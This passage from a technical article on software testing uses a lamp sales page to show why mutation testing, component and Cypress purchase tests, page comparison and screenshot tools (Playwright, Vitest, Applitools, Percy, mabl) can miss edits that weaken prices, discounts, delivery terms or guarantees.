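StrykerJS, a mutation testing tool for JavaScript, can create a mutant by replacing `>` with `>=`. Tests with one lamp ($49) and two lamps ($98) pass either way, so the mutant survives. To kill it, the programmer has to add a test with an order of exactly $75, for which the original code charges $6 and the mutant charges nothing. Writing that test requires the programmer to decide whether the rule is "over $75" or "$75 or more".

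It treats text much more crudely. According to Stryker's *supported mutators*, the tool makes these changes to strings:

- It replaces a string that contains text with an empty one.
- It replaces an empty string with "Stryker was here!".
- It empties a template string, the kind that `formatPrice` uses to put a dollar sign before the amount.

No mutator on the list rewords a sentence, removes a phrase from one, or changes a number such as 75 to another number. None of the five edits to the lamp page resembles a mutant that Stryker would make.

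Stryker's results on the lamp code could even be misleading. Stryker would change `t('guarantee.body')` to `t('')`. The substitute would then return an empty string, the query for "guarantee.body" would find nothing, and the test would fail, so Stryker would count the mutant as killed. A programmer might conclude that the tests protect the guarantee, but Stryker would have blanked only the key. It wouldn't alter the sentence itself under the default settings in Stryker's *Configuration*, which select JavaScript, TypeScript, HTML and similar files but not JSON.

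The mutant that blanks `'sale.claim'` would survive, because the test has no query for that line. The programmer could close this gap by adding `screen.getByText('sale.claim')`. That would raise the mutation score, but the test would still pass if "save up to 40%" became "save 40%".

If the shop keeps the guarantee as an ordinary string in a JavaScript file, Stryker can replace it with an empty string. A test that checks for the word "guarantee" would kill that mutant, because an empty paragraph doesn't contain the word. The same test passes after the refund edit, because the weakened sentence still contains it. The test would also accept "This lamp comes without any guarantee". Killing the mutant shows only that the test rejects an empty string.

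Stryker can expose a loose text check when the string starts out empty. In an example from UCSB CS156's *Mutation Testing*, a page for a university programming course, a test checked that a form field contained "ANTH". Stryker put "Stryker was here!" in a value that should have started empty, and the test still passed because the result contained "ANTH". The course fixed this by requiring the whole text to match. The text of a guarantee isn't empty to begin with, so Stryker doesn't give the programmer the same reason to check the whole sentence.

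### Leaving text out of the score

Teams can also exclude strings from mutation testing altogether. One line in Stryker's configuration does this for the whole project:

```json
{ "mutator": { "excludedMutations": ["StringLiteral"] } }
```

The configuration page uses this setting as an example. Stryker's *Disable mutants* describes two narrower methods, a comment beside a line and a plugin that skips a chosen pattern of code. Excluded mutants stay in the report, marked as ignored, but don't affect the mutation score. A team could therefore have a perfect score even if Stryker tested no changes to strings.

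This can be sensible because many strings in a web program are hidden identifiers or other technical labels, and few teams would want to write a test for each one. The UCSB course, for example, mentions surviving mutants in identifiers that exist only for tests.

Another setting can exclude sales text by accident. Stryker calls a mutant *static* if it runs only while the file is loading, as happens with a string defined outside any function. Static mutants are slow to test, and a team can turn on `ignoreStatic` to skip them. They then don't count towards the score, according to Stryker's *Static mutants*. Mutants of sales sentences stored as constants outside any function would be skipped too.

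Mutation tools could handle text better if they had mutators designed for it. *Mutation Operators for Mutation Testing of Angular Web Applications* reports that mutators designed for the Angular web framework produced fewer mutants than traditional ones, but that these mutants were more realistic and harder to kill. Developers could take the same approach to commercial text, with mutators that change "will" to "may", delete "up to" or alter a digit in a price. If one of these mutants survived, it would show that no test checks that part of the text.

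Such a tool would also produce changes that no test needs to catch, like the wording-only edit. Mutation testing has the same problem with code. Stryker's documentation gives the example of a function that returns the larger of two numbers, where changing `<` to `<=` never changes the result. A programmer can sometimes prove that two versions of code are equivalent, but whether two versions of a guarantee are equivalent depends on how customers read them.

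### Searching for the words a customer sees

Programmers who write component tests might object that the lamp test is badly written. Testing Library's *About Queries* advises finding elements as users do, by their role, label or visible text, and using hidden identifiers only when those don't work. A test that follows this advice and loads the real `en.json` does read the guarantee.

Whether a test detects the refund edit depends on how much of the sentence it checks. In Testing Library, a pattern between slashes can match any part of an element's text, and an `i` after the closing slash makes the match ignore capitalization. A string in quotation marks must match the element's full text by default.

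| Query | Refund edit | Wording-only edit |
|---|---|---|
| `getByText(/guarantee/i)` | Passes | Passes |
| `getByText(/money-back guarantee/i)` | Passes | Fails |
| `getByText(/we will refund the full price/i)` | Fails | Passes |
| `getByText('Money-back guarantee: return it within 30 days and we will refund the full price.')` | Fails | Fails |

The query for "money-back guarantee" fails on the edit that probably doesn't matter and passes on the one that does. The query for "we will refund the full price" gives the right result for both edits, but only because its author already knew which words the promise depended on. That query would still pass if someone changed 30 days to 3.

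Matching the full sentence is the safest way to test a guarantee, although the test will then fail whenever someone corrects a comma. The objection is therefore right about what component tests can do. But a programmer who only wants to confirm that the guarantee is on the page has no reason to type all fourteen words, because the shortest query is enough.

Searching for the word "guarantee" is especially unreliable here because the word also appears in the key. With the substitute in place, `/guarantee/i` matches "guarantee.body", and a programmer could easily believe that the test had found the sentence. The same can happen with the real library because i18next, by default, treats an empty string in a translation file as missing. If someone blanked the guarantee in `en.json` and no fallback language supplied one, customers would see "guarantee.body" on the page and the test would pass.

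### The result for each edit

The table shows the results for the price formatter's test, the component test as written, and a stricter component test. The stricter version loads the real `en.json` and queries every line of the offer by its full text, but keeps the same `lamp` fixture. The results come from reading the code above, not from running it.

| Edit | Price formatter | Component test as written | Stricter component test |
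|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Discount | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Former-price | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Delivery | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Wording-only | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The stricter test still misses the former-price and delivery edits because both change the product record, and the test uses a fixture instead of that record. A test that loaded the live record would catch them, but it would also fail whenever the shop changed a price on purpose.

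## Why end-to-end purchase tests still pass

A component test can miss an edit because it never loads the edited text. An end-to-end test runs the whole shop in a browser, so the browser displays the same words a customer would see, provided the edit has reached the copy of the shop under test.

The test below buys one lamp. It uses Cypress, a popular tool for testing websites in a browser, and assumes a test customer with a saved address.

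```js
it('buys one lamp', () => {
  cy.visit('/lamp');
  cy.get('[data-cy="add-to-cart"]').click();
  cy.get('[data-cy="checkout"]').click();
  cy.get('[data-cy="card-number"]').type('4242424242424242');
  cy.get('[data-cy="pay"]').click();
  cy.get('[data-cy="confirmation"]').should('be.visible');
  cy.get('[data-cy="total"]').should('have.text', '$55');
});
```

The first five commands open the page, put a lamp in the cart, go to the checkout, enter a test card number, and pay. The last two check that a confirmation appears and that the total is $55, which is $49 for the lamp and $6 for delivery.

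*Are Autonomous Web Agents Good Testers?* describes an end-to-end test as a table with one column for actions and another for assertions, in which some steps have no assertion. In the lamp test, only the last step has one. But a test can also fail at an action. According to a guide to locators on the web development site CSS-Tricks, Cypress fails the test if an element doesn't appear in time, or if a button is hidden, disabled or covered when the test tries to click it. An edit that broke the layout so that something covered "Add to cart" would stop the test, but none of the five edits is likely to do that.

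| Edit | The page now reads | What the shop does | Purchase test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | we may refund | Refunds $49, as before | Passes |
| Discount | save 40% | Charges $49, which is 38% below $79 | Passes |
| Former-price | Was $99 | Charges $49 | Passes |
| Delivery | Free delivery | Charges $6 for delivery | Passes |
| Wording-only | Satisfaction guarantee | Refunds $49, as before | Passes |

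The browser displays the whole offer, but no line of the test refers to it. *Assessing Behavioral Validation in UI Component Test Suites Using Inferred Metamorphic Relations* (2026) uses the term "oracle gap" for behaviour that a test exercises without explicitly checking it. The paper is about components, but end-to-end purchase tests have the same gap.

A purchase test might catch one of the edits in a slightly different shop. Many carts show how much the customer has saved. If this cart calculated that amount by subtracting the current price from the former price, the former-price edit would change "You save $30" to "You save $50", and a test that checked this line would fail.

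Testing returns as well as purchases wouldn't catch the refund edit. A test that buys a lamp, sends it back and checks for a $49 refund would still pass, because the edit weakens the guarantee without changing the refund program.

### Confirming the wrong charge

The delivery edit is the most awkward of the five for this test, which passes only if the checkout goes on charging the $6.

Suppose the shop honours the new sentence by dropping the delivery fee. The total for one lamp falls to $49, and the test fails because it expected $55. A programmer who sees this failure but doesn't know about the new sentence on the product page may well restore the fee, thinking somebody removed it by mistake.

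More purchase tests wouldn't solve the problem. The shop could add a test that buys two lamps and checks for a total of $98, with no delivery charge. The two tests would give decent evidence that the checkout charges for delivery on small orders and not on large ones. But both would still pass after the edit, because it removed the $75 condition from the page and left it in the program.

It also matters where the $55 comes from. Instead of typing the number, a programmer could import the shop's own `deliveryFee` function and calculate the expected total:

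```js
const expected = `$${49 + deliveryFee(49)}`;
```

This saves work when the fee changes, but it weakens the test. If a mistake in `deliveryFee` raised the fee to $60, the checkout would charge $109, but the test would still pass because its expected total would also be $109. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, calls an expected value *state-anchored* if it comes from the code under test and *specification-anchored* if it comes from another source, such as a constant or a published procedure.

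Canedo used an air traffic simulator to measure how the source of a test's expected values affects the faults it catches. One test checked the width of a holding pattern, the racetrack-shaped loop that an aircraft flies while it waits. A planted fault lowered the aircraft's speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made the loop 24% too narrow. The test allowed a difference of only 6%, but it passed because it calculated the expected width with the same function and wrong speed as the simulator. When Canedo took the expected values from published flight procedures instead, the tests caught 8 more of the 46 planted faults. The study covered only one system, and Canedo both built and evaluated the tests, but the same problem can occur in any software test that calculates its expected values with the code it checks.

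Typing $55 into the lamp test avoids this fault. The number no longer depends on the checkout code, so the test can catch a checkout that charges too much. But the number doesn't depend on the product page either, so the test can't catch an overstated offer there.

### How a test finds a button

The locators in the lamp test use `data-cy` attributes, hidden identifiers that exist only for tests. The programmer could have used the words on the buttons instead.

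Cypress' *Best Practices* compares six ways to find a button marked "Submit":

| Locator | Finds the button by | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| `cy.get('button')` | Its type | Never |
| `cy.get('.btn.btn-large')` | Its styling | Never |
| `cy.get('#main')` | Its ID | Sparingly |
| `cy.get('[name="submission"]')` | Its name in the form | Sparingly |
| `cy.contains('Submit')` | Its visible text | Depends |
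| `cy.get('[data-cy="submit"]')` | An attribute added for tests | Always |

Cypress suggests choosing between an element's text and a data attribute by asking, "If the content of the element changed would you want the test to fail?" If so, the programmer should find the element by its text. If the test should still pass when "Submit" becomes "Save", a data attribute is better. On its example page, Cypress warns that the text locator is "still coupled to text content that may change" and describes the data attribute as insulated from all changes.

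The CSS-Tricks guide is less keen on data attributes, because a test that finds a button by a hidden attribute won't notice that the button's label has disappeared, though users need that label to find the button. The guide therefore recommends finding buttons and form fields by the labels that people use. A test that does this fails when a label disappears, which the guide calls the "good kind of brittle".

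A team may never weigh the two positions. Cypress offers a rule that enforces data attributes automatically through ESLint, a program that checks code for common mistakes. It also packages its advice for AI coding tools, so the tests those tools write will probably follow the same convention.

### Why teams avoid text that may change

Teams have good reason to want stable locators. *ReproBreak* (Santos de Moura, Adamietz and colleagues, 2026) searched the histories of 359 open-source projects that use the browser-testing tools Cypress or Playwright, and found 9,572 changes to locators across 211 of them.

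A programmer might change a locator just to tidy it up, so Santos de Moura and colleagues checked whether the changes had been necessary. In four projects, they put the old locator back into the updated version and reran the test. Of the 580 changes they checked, 449 (77%) were real breaks, meaning that the test failed with the old locator and passed with the new one. More than half of these breaks (258) came from a single project, so the percentage may not be typical. They don't report how many breaks rewording caused. They focus mainly on changes in a page's structure, such as a renamed styling class, that make a test fail although the website still works.

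People may start to ignore a test that keeps failing for unimportant reasons. *Investigating the Adoption and Maintenance of Web GUI Testing*, a study of 472 open-source web applications by Di Meglio, Starace and colleagues, provides some evidence of this. It includes data on issues (entries in a project's list of problems) that concerned browser tests. Automated systems had opened 600 of the closed issues, and 244 of these (40.7%) had lapsed because nobody worked on them, compared with about 4% of those opened by hand.

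Of the 244 lapsed issues, 85 (35%) had labels for slow or flaky tests, compared with 12% of the automatic issues that developers had taken up. A *flaky* test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. All 41 automatic issues with these labels that were still open came from WooCommerce, which makes software for online shops.

These figures are about flaky tests, which fail at random, so they support the case against text locators only indirectly. A test that fails after a rewording has correctly detected a change. But if changes like "Submit" to "Save" break a test every week, the people who have to repair it may not care about the distinction.

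### Text that nobody clicks

Cypress sensibly has programmers ask whether a change to an element's wording should make the test fail. For the guarantee, the answer is surely yes, but programmers ask this only about elements that the test uses. The purchase test uses six: two buttons that lead to the checkout, a card field, a payment button, the confirmation and the total. Buying a lamp doesn't require clicking the guarantee, so the programmer writes no locator for it and never has to answer the question.

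The test would pass after all five edits even if it didn't use data attributes. Suppose the programmer follows the CSS-Tricks guide and finds every button by its visible text, with commands such as `cy.contains('Add to cart')`. The test now fails if someone rewords a button, but the five edits change other parts of the page.

A text edit can sometimes make these tests fail. If the guarantee's heading were a link to the returns policy, and a test located that link by its text, the wording-only edit would break the test, but the refund edit wouldn't because it doesn't change the heading.

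To check the offer, someone has to add it to the test on purpose. One more command after `cy.visit` is enough for the delivery line:

```js
cy.get('[data-cy="delivery"]')
  .should('have.text', 'Free delivery on orders over $75.');
```

This command finds the paragraph by its data attribute and then checks its words, so the same test can have a stable locator and a strict check on important text. After the delivery edit, the command finds "Free delivery." and the test fails.

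The extra command takes little time to run. Cypress advises against splitting end-to-end tests into many small ones with a single assertion each, because resetting the browser between tests is much slower than making another check. The larger burden is keeping the expected sentence up to date.

A purchase test can check wording with `cy.contains`, which Cypress recommends for text that matters. But this command, like the looser queries in the component tests, can match part of a line, so `cy.contains('Free delivery on orders over $75')` would still pass if an editor added a qualifier such as "for members" at the end.

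The CSS-Tricks guide suggests reducing upkeep by having tests import their expected text from the same source as the page. As with the translation file in the component tests, an edit to the source then changes both the page and the expected text. The guide prefers this approach because wording should be a matter for editorial review, and the test only has to show that the approved text appears. That is reasonable if somebody does review the wording. The guide also mentions a compromise, in which component tests import the text and end-to-end tests keep their own copy. An end-to-end test would then catch an edit to any sentence it had a copy of.

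### What teams check in practice

It is hard to tell how many real purchase tests include a line like the one for delivery. Published studies have counted browser tests, locators and assertions, but apparently not how many assertions concern prices, conditions or guarantees.

Di Meglio and colleagues counted every assertion and locator that developers had added or deleted, in both new and existing tests, across 83 projects. The projects use Selenium, an older browser-testing tool. On average, developers had added 272 assertions per project and deleted 194, compared with 41 locators added and 64 deleted. Expected results seem to take more upkeep than locators, at least in these projects, and teams accept that work. But the count doesn't distinguish between a new cart total and a new guarantee sentence.

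Two other findings suggest why an outdated expectation might go unnoticed. Test files lasted a median of 372 days and were modified a median of only three times. The typical project had 104 contributors to its application code, but only four people maintained its browser tests. Everyone who worked on the tests also wrote application code. In a shop, these developers would probably know how the checkout calculates a delivery fee, but they might not hear about a change to the sales text.

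### Comparing whole pages instead

A test can also check more of the page, without anyone typing out the sentences, by going through the same steps and comparing each page with a baseline. Three researchers at the University of Genoa tried this in two related papers, using Recheck, the tool from Rößler's company.

For the experiment in Leotta, Paparella and Ricca (2023), in *Mutta*, a professional tester wrote browser tests for two applications. Petclinic is a small sample program for managing a veterinary clinic, and Shopizer is a full online shop. The tester first wrote the steps without any checks, 31 scripts for Petclinic and 53 for Shopizer, and then made three versions of each set:

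- **Assertions.** The tester chose the values to check, typically one on the current page, such as the total in a cart.
- **Explicit comparison.** At points that the tester chose, Recheck compared the page or part of it with a stored copy.
- **Implicit comparison.** Recheck made a comparison after every action in the browser.

All three versions performed the same actions, so any difference in the results had to come from the checks. The researchers then used their own program, Mutta, to run mutation testing on each application as a whole.

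For Petclinic, the tests ran the faulty line in 98 of 107 cases. Shopizer was harder because its 86,000 lines of code produced 15,025 possible faults. The tests reached 1,882 of them, and running one set of tests on all 1,882 would have taken about 220 hours. The researchers cut the number to 491 by taking at most three from each section of code, and spread the work over ten virtual machines.

| Faults detected | Petclinic (98 faults) | Shopizer (491 faults) |
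|---|---|---|
| Assertions | 80 (82%) | 190 (39%) |
| Explicit comparison | 88 (90%) | 249 (51%) |
| Implicit comparison | 89 (91%) | 255 (52%) |

On Shopizer, the comparisons caught 31% and 34% more faults than the assertions. Leotta and colleagues think this is because a bug in complicated code can change a page in unforeseen ways, which a check on a single value is likely to miss. The result fits the theory of Staats and colleagues about oracles that observe more. All three methods still missed almost half of the Shopizer faults, some of which may have had no effect on any page the tests opened.

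In the earlier paper, *Comparing the Effectiveness of Assertions with Differential Testing*, Leotta, Paparella and Ricca (2022) found that tests took about as long to write with assertions as with differential testing. Explicit comparison took 33% longer to run than assertions, and implicit comparison, which checks after every action, took 3.6 times as long as assertions. They recommended explicit comparison, which seems right for the faults they planted, since implicit comparison caught only one more fault in Petclinic and six more in Shopizer.

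The experiments are several years old and involved one tester and two applications. More importantly for the lamp page, the faults were all changes to Java code on the server. In Petclinic, 31% made a piece of code return an empty string, 24% removed a call to another piece of code and 21% reversed a condition. A fault of the first kind might blank out a guarantee, but none of the faults would turn "we will refund" into "we may refund". The 34% is therefore not an estimate of how many more reworded promises a whole-page comparison would catch.

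The gap could be much wider for rewording. The purchase test with its two assertions catches none of the five edits, while a comparison of the complete lamp page would catch them all. But one of the five is the wording-only edit, which probably needs no correction. The experiments don't show how common such alarms would be, because the researchers introduced only faults. A sales page with new offers every week is not very stable, and the researchers warn that comparison with an earlier version suits stable software and can harm testing when a lot changes between versions.

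### Which pages the comparison covers

With explicit comparison, the tester has to choose where to make the comparison. This limitation hardly showed in the experiments but would matter on a sales page. In a purchase test, the natural place is the end, where the two assertions are now. Recheck would then compare the whole confirmation page with its stored copy, but not the lamp page, where the test only clicks "Add to cart". All five edits would still pass unless the confirmation page repeated the offer.

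The tester could catch the edits by adding a comparison just after the test opens the lamp page. Implicit comparison should do this automatically, so its small advantage in the experiments might become decisive for sales text. Recheck also stores styling in its copies, so it could detect a qualifier that a stylesheet had hidden.

Either method still depends on what the team tells Recheck to ignore. Some parts of a page, such as a clock, change without any fault and would make the test fail every time. The tester in the experiments wrote *ignore rules* to exclude them, using only as many as the tests needed to pass. A shop whose prices change daily might reasonably exclude the line "Was $79, now $49", and the comparison would then miss the former-price edit. If the team excluded the whole offer box for simplicity, the comparison would miss all five edits.

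## How screenshot tests tolerate small text changes

Recheck compares the markup and styling behind a page. A screenshot test, or visual regression test, compares pictures of the page pixel by pixel. An edit that changes what the text promises may change very few pixels.

Playwright needs only a few lines for a screenshot test of the lamp page:

```js
test('the lamp page looks the same', async ({ page }) => {
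  await page.goto('/lamp');
  await expect(page).toHaveScreenshot('lamp.png', { maxDiffPixelRatio: 0.001 });
});
```

The test runs as follows:

1. Playwright opens the page, stops any animations and takes screenshots until two in a row are identical.
2. It lines up the last screenshot with the baseline. The two must be the same size, because *pixelmatch*, the library that does the comparing, accepts only pictures with equal dimensions.
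3. It compares the colour of each pixel with the colour at the same position in the baseline.
4. It counts the pixels whose colours differ by more than a set amount.
5. The test fails if the count is above the tolerance, which the last line of the test sets at 0.1% of the picture.

In the earlier notation, *f*(*p*) is the picture, *e* is the baseline, *d* is the number of differing pixels and τ is the number allowed.

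### The colour threshold and the tolerance

The test has two easily confused limits. The *colour threshold* is how much a pixel's colour must differ to count as changed, and the tolerance is how many changed pixels the test allows.

The colour threshold runs from 0 (strict) to 1 (lax), with a default of 0.2 in Playwright's *PageAssertions* and 0.1 in Vitest. The difference between black letters and a white background is far above both defaults, so a new letter registers. Pale grey small print is much closer in colour to white, so an edit to it might hardly register.

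Vitest and pixelmatch also ignore pixels that they classify as *anti-aliasing*, the intermediate shades that a browser uses to smooth the edges of letters. Small, thin letters are mostly edges, so the tools may undercount the pixels that a new word changes.

Playwright and Vitest accept no differing pixels unless the team sets a tolerance. The testing company QA Wolf warns that a Playwright test without a tolerance fails on minor rendering differences. Some commercial services have much higher default tolerances. LoadFocus' *Visual Regression Testing* lists a default of 10% and other options from 0.5% to 50%. Autify's *Release Notes* (2026) announced in July that the default for new screenshot checks would rise from 0% to 5%.

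### How many pixels the edits change

Suppose the browser window is 1,280 pixels wide and 720 tall, so the screenshot contains 921,600 pixels. The former-price edit changes one digit, which at an ordinary text size fits into a box about 9 pixels wide and 16 tall, or 144 pixels. If the font gives every digit the same width, as many do, nothing around the digit moves and at most 0.016% of the screenshot changes. The test therefore passes with a tolerance of 0.1%, which allows 921 pixels to change, and fails with a tolerance of zero.

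The discount edit affects a larger area because "40%" moves left to fill the gap. The affected strip originally held the ten characters of "up to 40%.", including spaces and the full stop. At 9 pixels per character and a line height of 28 pixels, it covers 90 × 28 = 2,520 pixels.

The table shows the results of the same method for the other edits, with each sentence of the offer on its own line. The last column is for a full-page screenshot 4,000 pixels tall.

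| Edit | Pixels changed, at most | Share of 1,280 × 720 | Share of 1,280 × 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 6,804 | 0.74% | 0.13% |
| Discount | 2,520 | 0.27% | 0.05% |
| Former-price | 144 | 0.016% | 0.003% |
| Delivery | 5,040 | 0.55% | 0.10% |
| Wording-only | 20,916 | 2.27% | 0.41% |

All these areas are upper bounds on the number of pixels that change. They include the white space in and around the letters, much of which stays white, so the real counts are probably a good deal lower. An edit is sure to pass if its upper bound is within the tolerance, but it may pass or fail if the bound is higher.

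The size of the picture matters because the tolerance is a percentage. A tolerance of 0.1% allows 921 pixels to change on the short picture and 5,120 on the long one. If the discount edit changes 1,500 pixels, the test fails on the short picture and passes on the long one. A team that switches to full-page pictures to check more of the page therefore makes the test less sensitive to changes in any one line. A fixed pixel limit would avoid this, but Vitest's *Visual Regression Testing* recommends a percentage so that the limit grows with the picture.

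The same guide includes a sample configuration with a tolerance of 1%, or 9,216 pixels on the short picture. All four edits that change the promise pass the test. The wording-only edit is the only one that could fail, because its longer heading pushes the rest of the guarantee to the right.

With a tolerance of 5%, the test would pass even if the shop replaced the entire offer with a completely different one of the same length. The offer's four lines contain 152 characters and cover at most 38,304 pixels, or 4.2% of the short picture.

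Screenshot tests are more likely to catch small text changes when they compare a smaller part of the page. Vitest's guide advises teams to capture single components where they can, mainly to avoid false alarms. If the box around the offer measures 800 by 150 pixels, the discount edit changes up to 2.1% of its pixels and could fail a test that allows 1%. The former-price edit changes only 0.12% and still passes. However, the guide's example for "text-heavy elements" allows 10%, and at that setting all four promise-changing edits pass again.

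Even with a low pixel limit, a screenshot test can miss a changed digit. Bug0's *Playwright visual regression testing* describes 100 pixels on a picture of this size as "effectively invisible to users", and Vitest's *browser.expect* uses the same limit in a sample configuration. The strokes of a 7 and a 9 fill only part of the 144-pixel box, so changing $79 to $99 could easily alter fewer than 100 pixels, even though customers would have no trouble telling the two prices apart.

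### When a harmless sentence fails the test

Suppose an editor adds "The shade is linen" to a description above the offer, and the new words start another line, moving everything below down by 28 pixels. If the lower 500 rows of the short picture move, they contain 640,000 pixels. Most of these may be white both before and after, but if only one in 20 differs, 32,000 pixels change, or 3.5% of the picture. The test then fails with a tolerance of 1%, although the same tolerance lets the weakened guarantee pass.

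The extra line also makes a full-page screenshot taller than the baseline. Pixelmatch can't compare images with different dimensions, so the test fails whatever the tolerance.

In *Visual Regression Testing*, Gerasymov (2026) describes the same problem when a new item in a page header makes a pixel comparison flag everything below it. He calls the result "technically accurate and completely useless for review". His post is on the site of Diffy, a screenshot service whose comparison tries to distinguish vertical shifts from real differences.

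Line breaks can also expose an edit that matters. In a column 280 pixels wide, "Free delivery on orders over $75." takes two lines, and the delivery edit shortens it to one. Everything below moves up, and the test will probably fail even with a fairly loose tolerance. The shop could therefore catch this edit when testing the page at phone width but miss it at desktop width.

### Why teams don't keep the tolerance at zero

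With a tolerance of zero and nothing excluded, a screenshot test detects all five edits, as long as the offer is in the screenshot and dark enough to read easily. Playwright and Vitest both behave this way by default. Argos' *Playwright Visual Regression Testing in CI* recommends starting at zero and raising the tolerance only for screenshots that "legitimately jitter".

Screenshot tests can raise false alarms when the same page renders differently on different machines. According to Vitest's guide, Windows, macOS and Linux draw text differently, and graphics drivers and browser versions add further differences. The guide strongly recommends running every test in the same environment, which should remove most of these differences. Animations and changing data also cause false alarms, though Playwright stops animations by default.

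Many teams will find it easier to raise a limit than to standardise their machines. Vitest marks differing pixels in red, and its guide says that if there are only a few red specks around text, "you probably just need to bump your threshold". This is usually good advice, but a changed digit in a price also shows up as a few red specks.

LoadFocus argues that a test with too tight a limit fails on every run until people ignore it, which is worse than missing some regressions. Autify gives a similar reason for its new default. They are right about broken layouts, which typically change tens of thousands of pixels and still fail a test with a 5% limit. A good limit for sales text is much harder to find. If another machine draws every letter on the page slightly differently, that can easily change more pixels than an edit to a former price. A tolerance high enough to ignore the rendering differences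 will then hide the price edit too.

### Text that never enters the comparison

Some edits pass even with the tolerance set to zero because the test never compares the text. In the simplest case, the offer is too far down the page. By default, Playwright captures only what fits in the browser window, so it misses anything that a customer has to scroll to see. The guarantee is the last line of the lamp's offer, so it is the most likely to be left out of the screenshot.

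LoadFocus compares two web addresses instead of using a stored baseline. Usually these are the live site and the *staging site*, a private copy where the company tries out changes. If both take their text from the same content management system, an edit appears on both, so the comparison shows no difference.

Teams also exclude text from the comparison on purpose, most directly with a *mask*. Playwright's mask covers a chosen element with a solid pink box in the new screenshot. If the baseline has the same box, the two images match there regardless of the words underneath. A mask over the offer therefore hides edits to it, just as a Recheck ignore rule does. Playwright can also apply a stylesheet that makes elements invisible while it takes the screenshot.

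Another method, included in Gerasymov's checklist for screenshot tools, is to run a script that swaps changing text for placeholder text. The test might then compare "Price goes here" with "Price goes here", a weakness it shares with a component test that displays a fixture.

### Comparing the layout and ignoring the words

Some tools can compare text less strictly without hiding it. Eyes, a visual testing product from Applitools, lets teams choose how closely it compares two screenshots. According to Applitools' *Match Levels and Regions*, the strict level reports any difference a person could see, including changes in text. The layout level ignores the wording and checks only that headings, images, buttons and blocks of text are still there and in the same relative positions.

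Applitools' *Working with Match Levels* gives a changed news headline as an example of a difference that the layout level doesn't report. Ignoring such differences is useful for comparing a German page with an English one, where the words should differ. On the lamp page, all five edits leave the same four lines in the same order, so the layout level should pass them all.

A third level, called Dynamic, is now the default for web tests. It compares most of the page strictly, but for text that fits certain patterns, such as dates, numbers and currency amounts, it checks only that the new text has a valid format. The documentation's example is a date, which can change to any other date without the tool reporting a difference. By the same rule, a price could change from "$79" to "$99" without being reported.

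The table shows what each level should report. It follows from Applitools' descriptions, not from a trial of the product.

| Edit | Strict | Dynamic (default) | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Reported | Reported | Ignored |
| Discount | Reported | Reported | Ignored |
| Former-price | Reported | Ignored | Ignored |
| Delivery | Reported | Reported | Ignored |
| Wording-only | Reported | Reported | Ignored |

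The default setting reports the edit that probably doesn't matter and misses the one that makes a true price claim false. It may also miss other important changes, such as a return period shortened from 30 days to 3 or a free delivery threshold raised from $75 to $175, because only a number changes.

On the other hand, the Dynamic level should catch the refund, discount and delivery edits, which would all pass a pixel comparison with a 1% tolerance. Applitools also highlights in yellow the text it treated as dynamic, so a careful reviewer can see which text didn't have to match the baseline. A company can switch the default back to strict.

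### Are prices likely to be left out?

Bug0 advises testers to "mask anything that changes between runs" and to remove masks later. Prices and promotions change often, so a shop that followed this advice on its live site would soon mask them.

The usual masking examples are less worrying, because a team that copied them would leave its prices unmasked. Argos suggests masking advertisements, timestamps and profile pictures, while Sauce Labs, another testing service, mentions timestamps, advertisements and animations. If the test builds the page from a fixture, the price stays the same between runs and doesn't need masking.

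The best evidence that tests exclude prices comes from Applitools. Its release notes (Applitools, 2026) list prices, dates and order numbers among the content that changes on every run. Applitools made its Dynamic setting the default for new tests in Eyes in June 2026 and in Autonomous in July. *Cover More Ground Without More Test Code* (Applitools, 2026) presents the July change as a fix for false positives, including prices that a strict comparison had flagged "even when nothing was broken". Existing Autonomous tests keep their old setting unless someone changes it.

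So a team that starts a new test with Applitools excludes price changes from the comparison by default. A vendor's default settings don't show how many shops exclude price changes this way, or how many mask their prices by hand in other tools.

In March 2026, Applitools added a setting called Regions Only to Autonomous, which limits the comparison to parts of the page that the team selects. Applitools suggests using it for "required disclosures, or pricing", among other things. A shop could compare only the offer, which seems a sensible way to monitor sales text. But the test passes by default until someone marks the regions, and if the comparison inside them is strict, someone would still have to review every intentional price change.

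### Products sold as AI visual review

Several companies now sell software that uses AI to select the visual differences that deserve attention. BrowserStack, which runs the screenshot service Percy, launched its Visual Review Agent on October 15, 2025, according to *BrowserStack Introduces Visual Review Agent to Scale Visual Testing with AI*, a press release published by News Nation. The agent draws boxes around "meaningful" changes and summarises them in plain language.

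BrowserStack says that the agent can filter out "minor pixel-level changes in text, fonts, or layout". Reviewers want this when another machine has drawn a letter slightly differently. But the former-price edit is also minor if "minor" refers to pixels. A good model might recognise that a new digit in a price is important, but it is unclear from the description whether this one does. Users can write their own rules about what to show or ignore, so a shop could presumably ask to see every change to a price or guarantee.

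BrowserStack also claims that the agent makes reviews three times as fast and filters out up to 40% of visual changes. As with the lamp sale, "up to" means the usual figure could be lower. More importantly, the 40% doesn't measure how many of the filtered changes would matter to customers, which a shop needs to know.

The testing company mabl claims that what it calls visual AI can infer what an element is for and detect whether it still serves that purpose. In mabl's example, a button that changes from blue to navy passes if it still looks clickable, but a submit button that fades into the background fails.

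This works well for a login form, whose purpose is easy to infer from its appearance. It is harder for a guarantee, which still looks like a guarantee, in the same place and typeface, when "will" is changed to "may". To catch that change, the software would have to interpret what the sentence commits the shop to. mabl's examples concern buttons, forms, loading screens and error messages, and mabl offers no measurements of how well the software handles changed claims.

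mabl's software also learns from its users. If they repeatedly accept changes in one part of the page, it becomes more tolerant of changes there. A shop that approves a new price every Monday could therefore teach it to accept any price, including a false one. The software considers changes in the code as well as the picture, but that may not help when an editor changes the text in a content management system and the code stays the same.

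Since June 2026, Applitools has attached a plain-English description to each difference it reports, including the old and new wording for short text changes. A note that "we will refund" has become "we may refund" would be far more useful than a red patch, if the person approving the change reads it. But Applitools describes only the differences it reports, so the former-price edit would probably never get a description under the default setting.

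Gerasymov considers AI good at reporting that a headline has changed or a section has disappeared, but not yet reliable at detecting small shifts in position. He would leave people to decide whether a change is a mistake. His view is encouraging for sales text, because a reworded guarantee is more like a changed headline than a small shift in position.

These accounts all come from companies with a product to sell. A fair test would edit a large set of sales pages, with some edits that change the promise and some that don't, and count how many of each kind each product showed to the reviewer. A shop could run a small version by making the five edits, one at a time, on a private copy of its site. It would have to repeat the test occasionally, because software that learns from approvals might stop reporting an edit it had reported before.

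## What accessibility tests check about text

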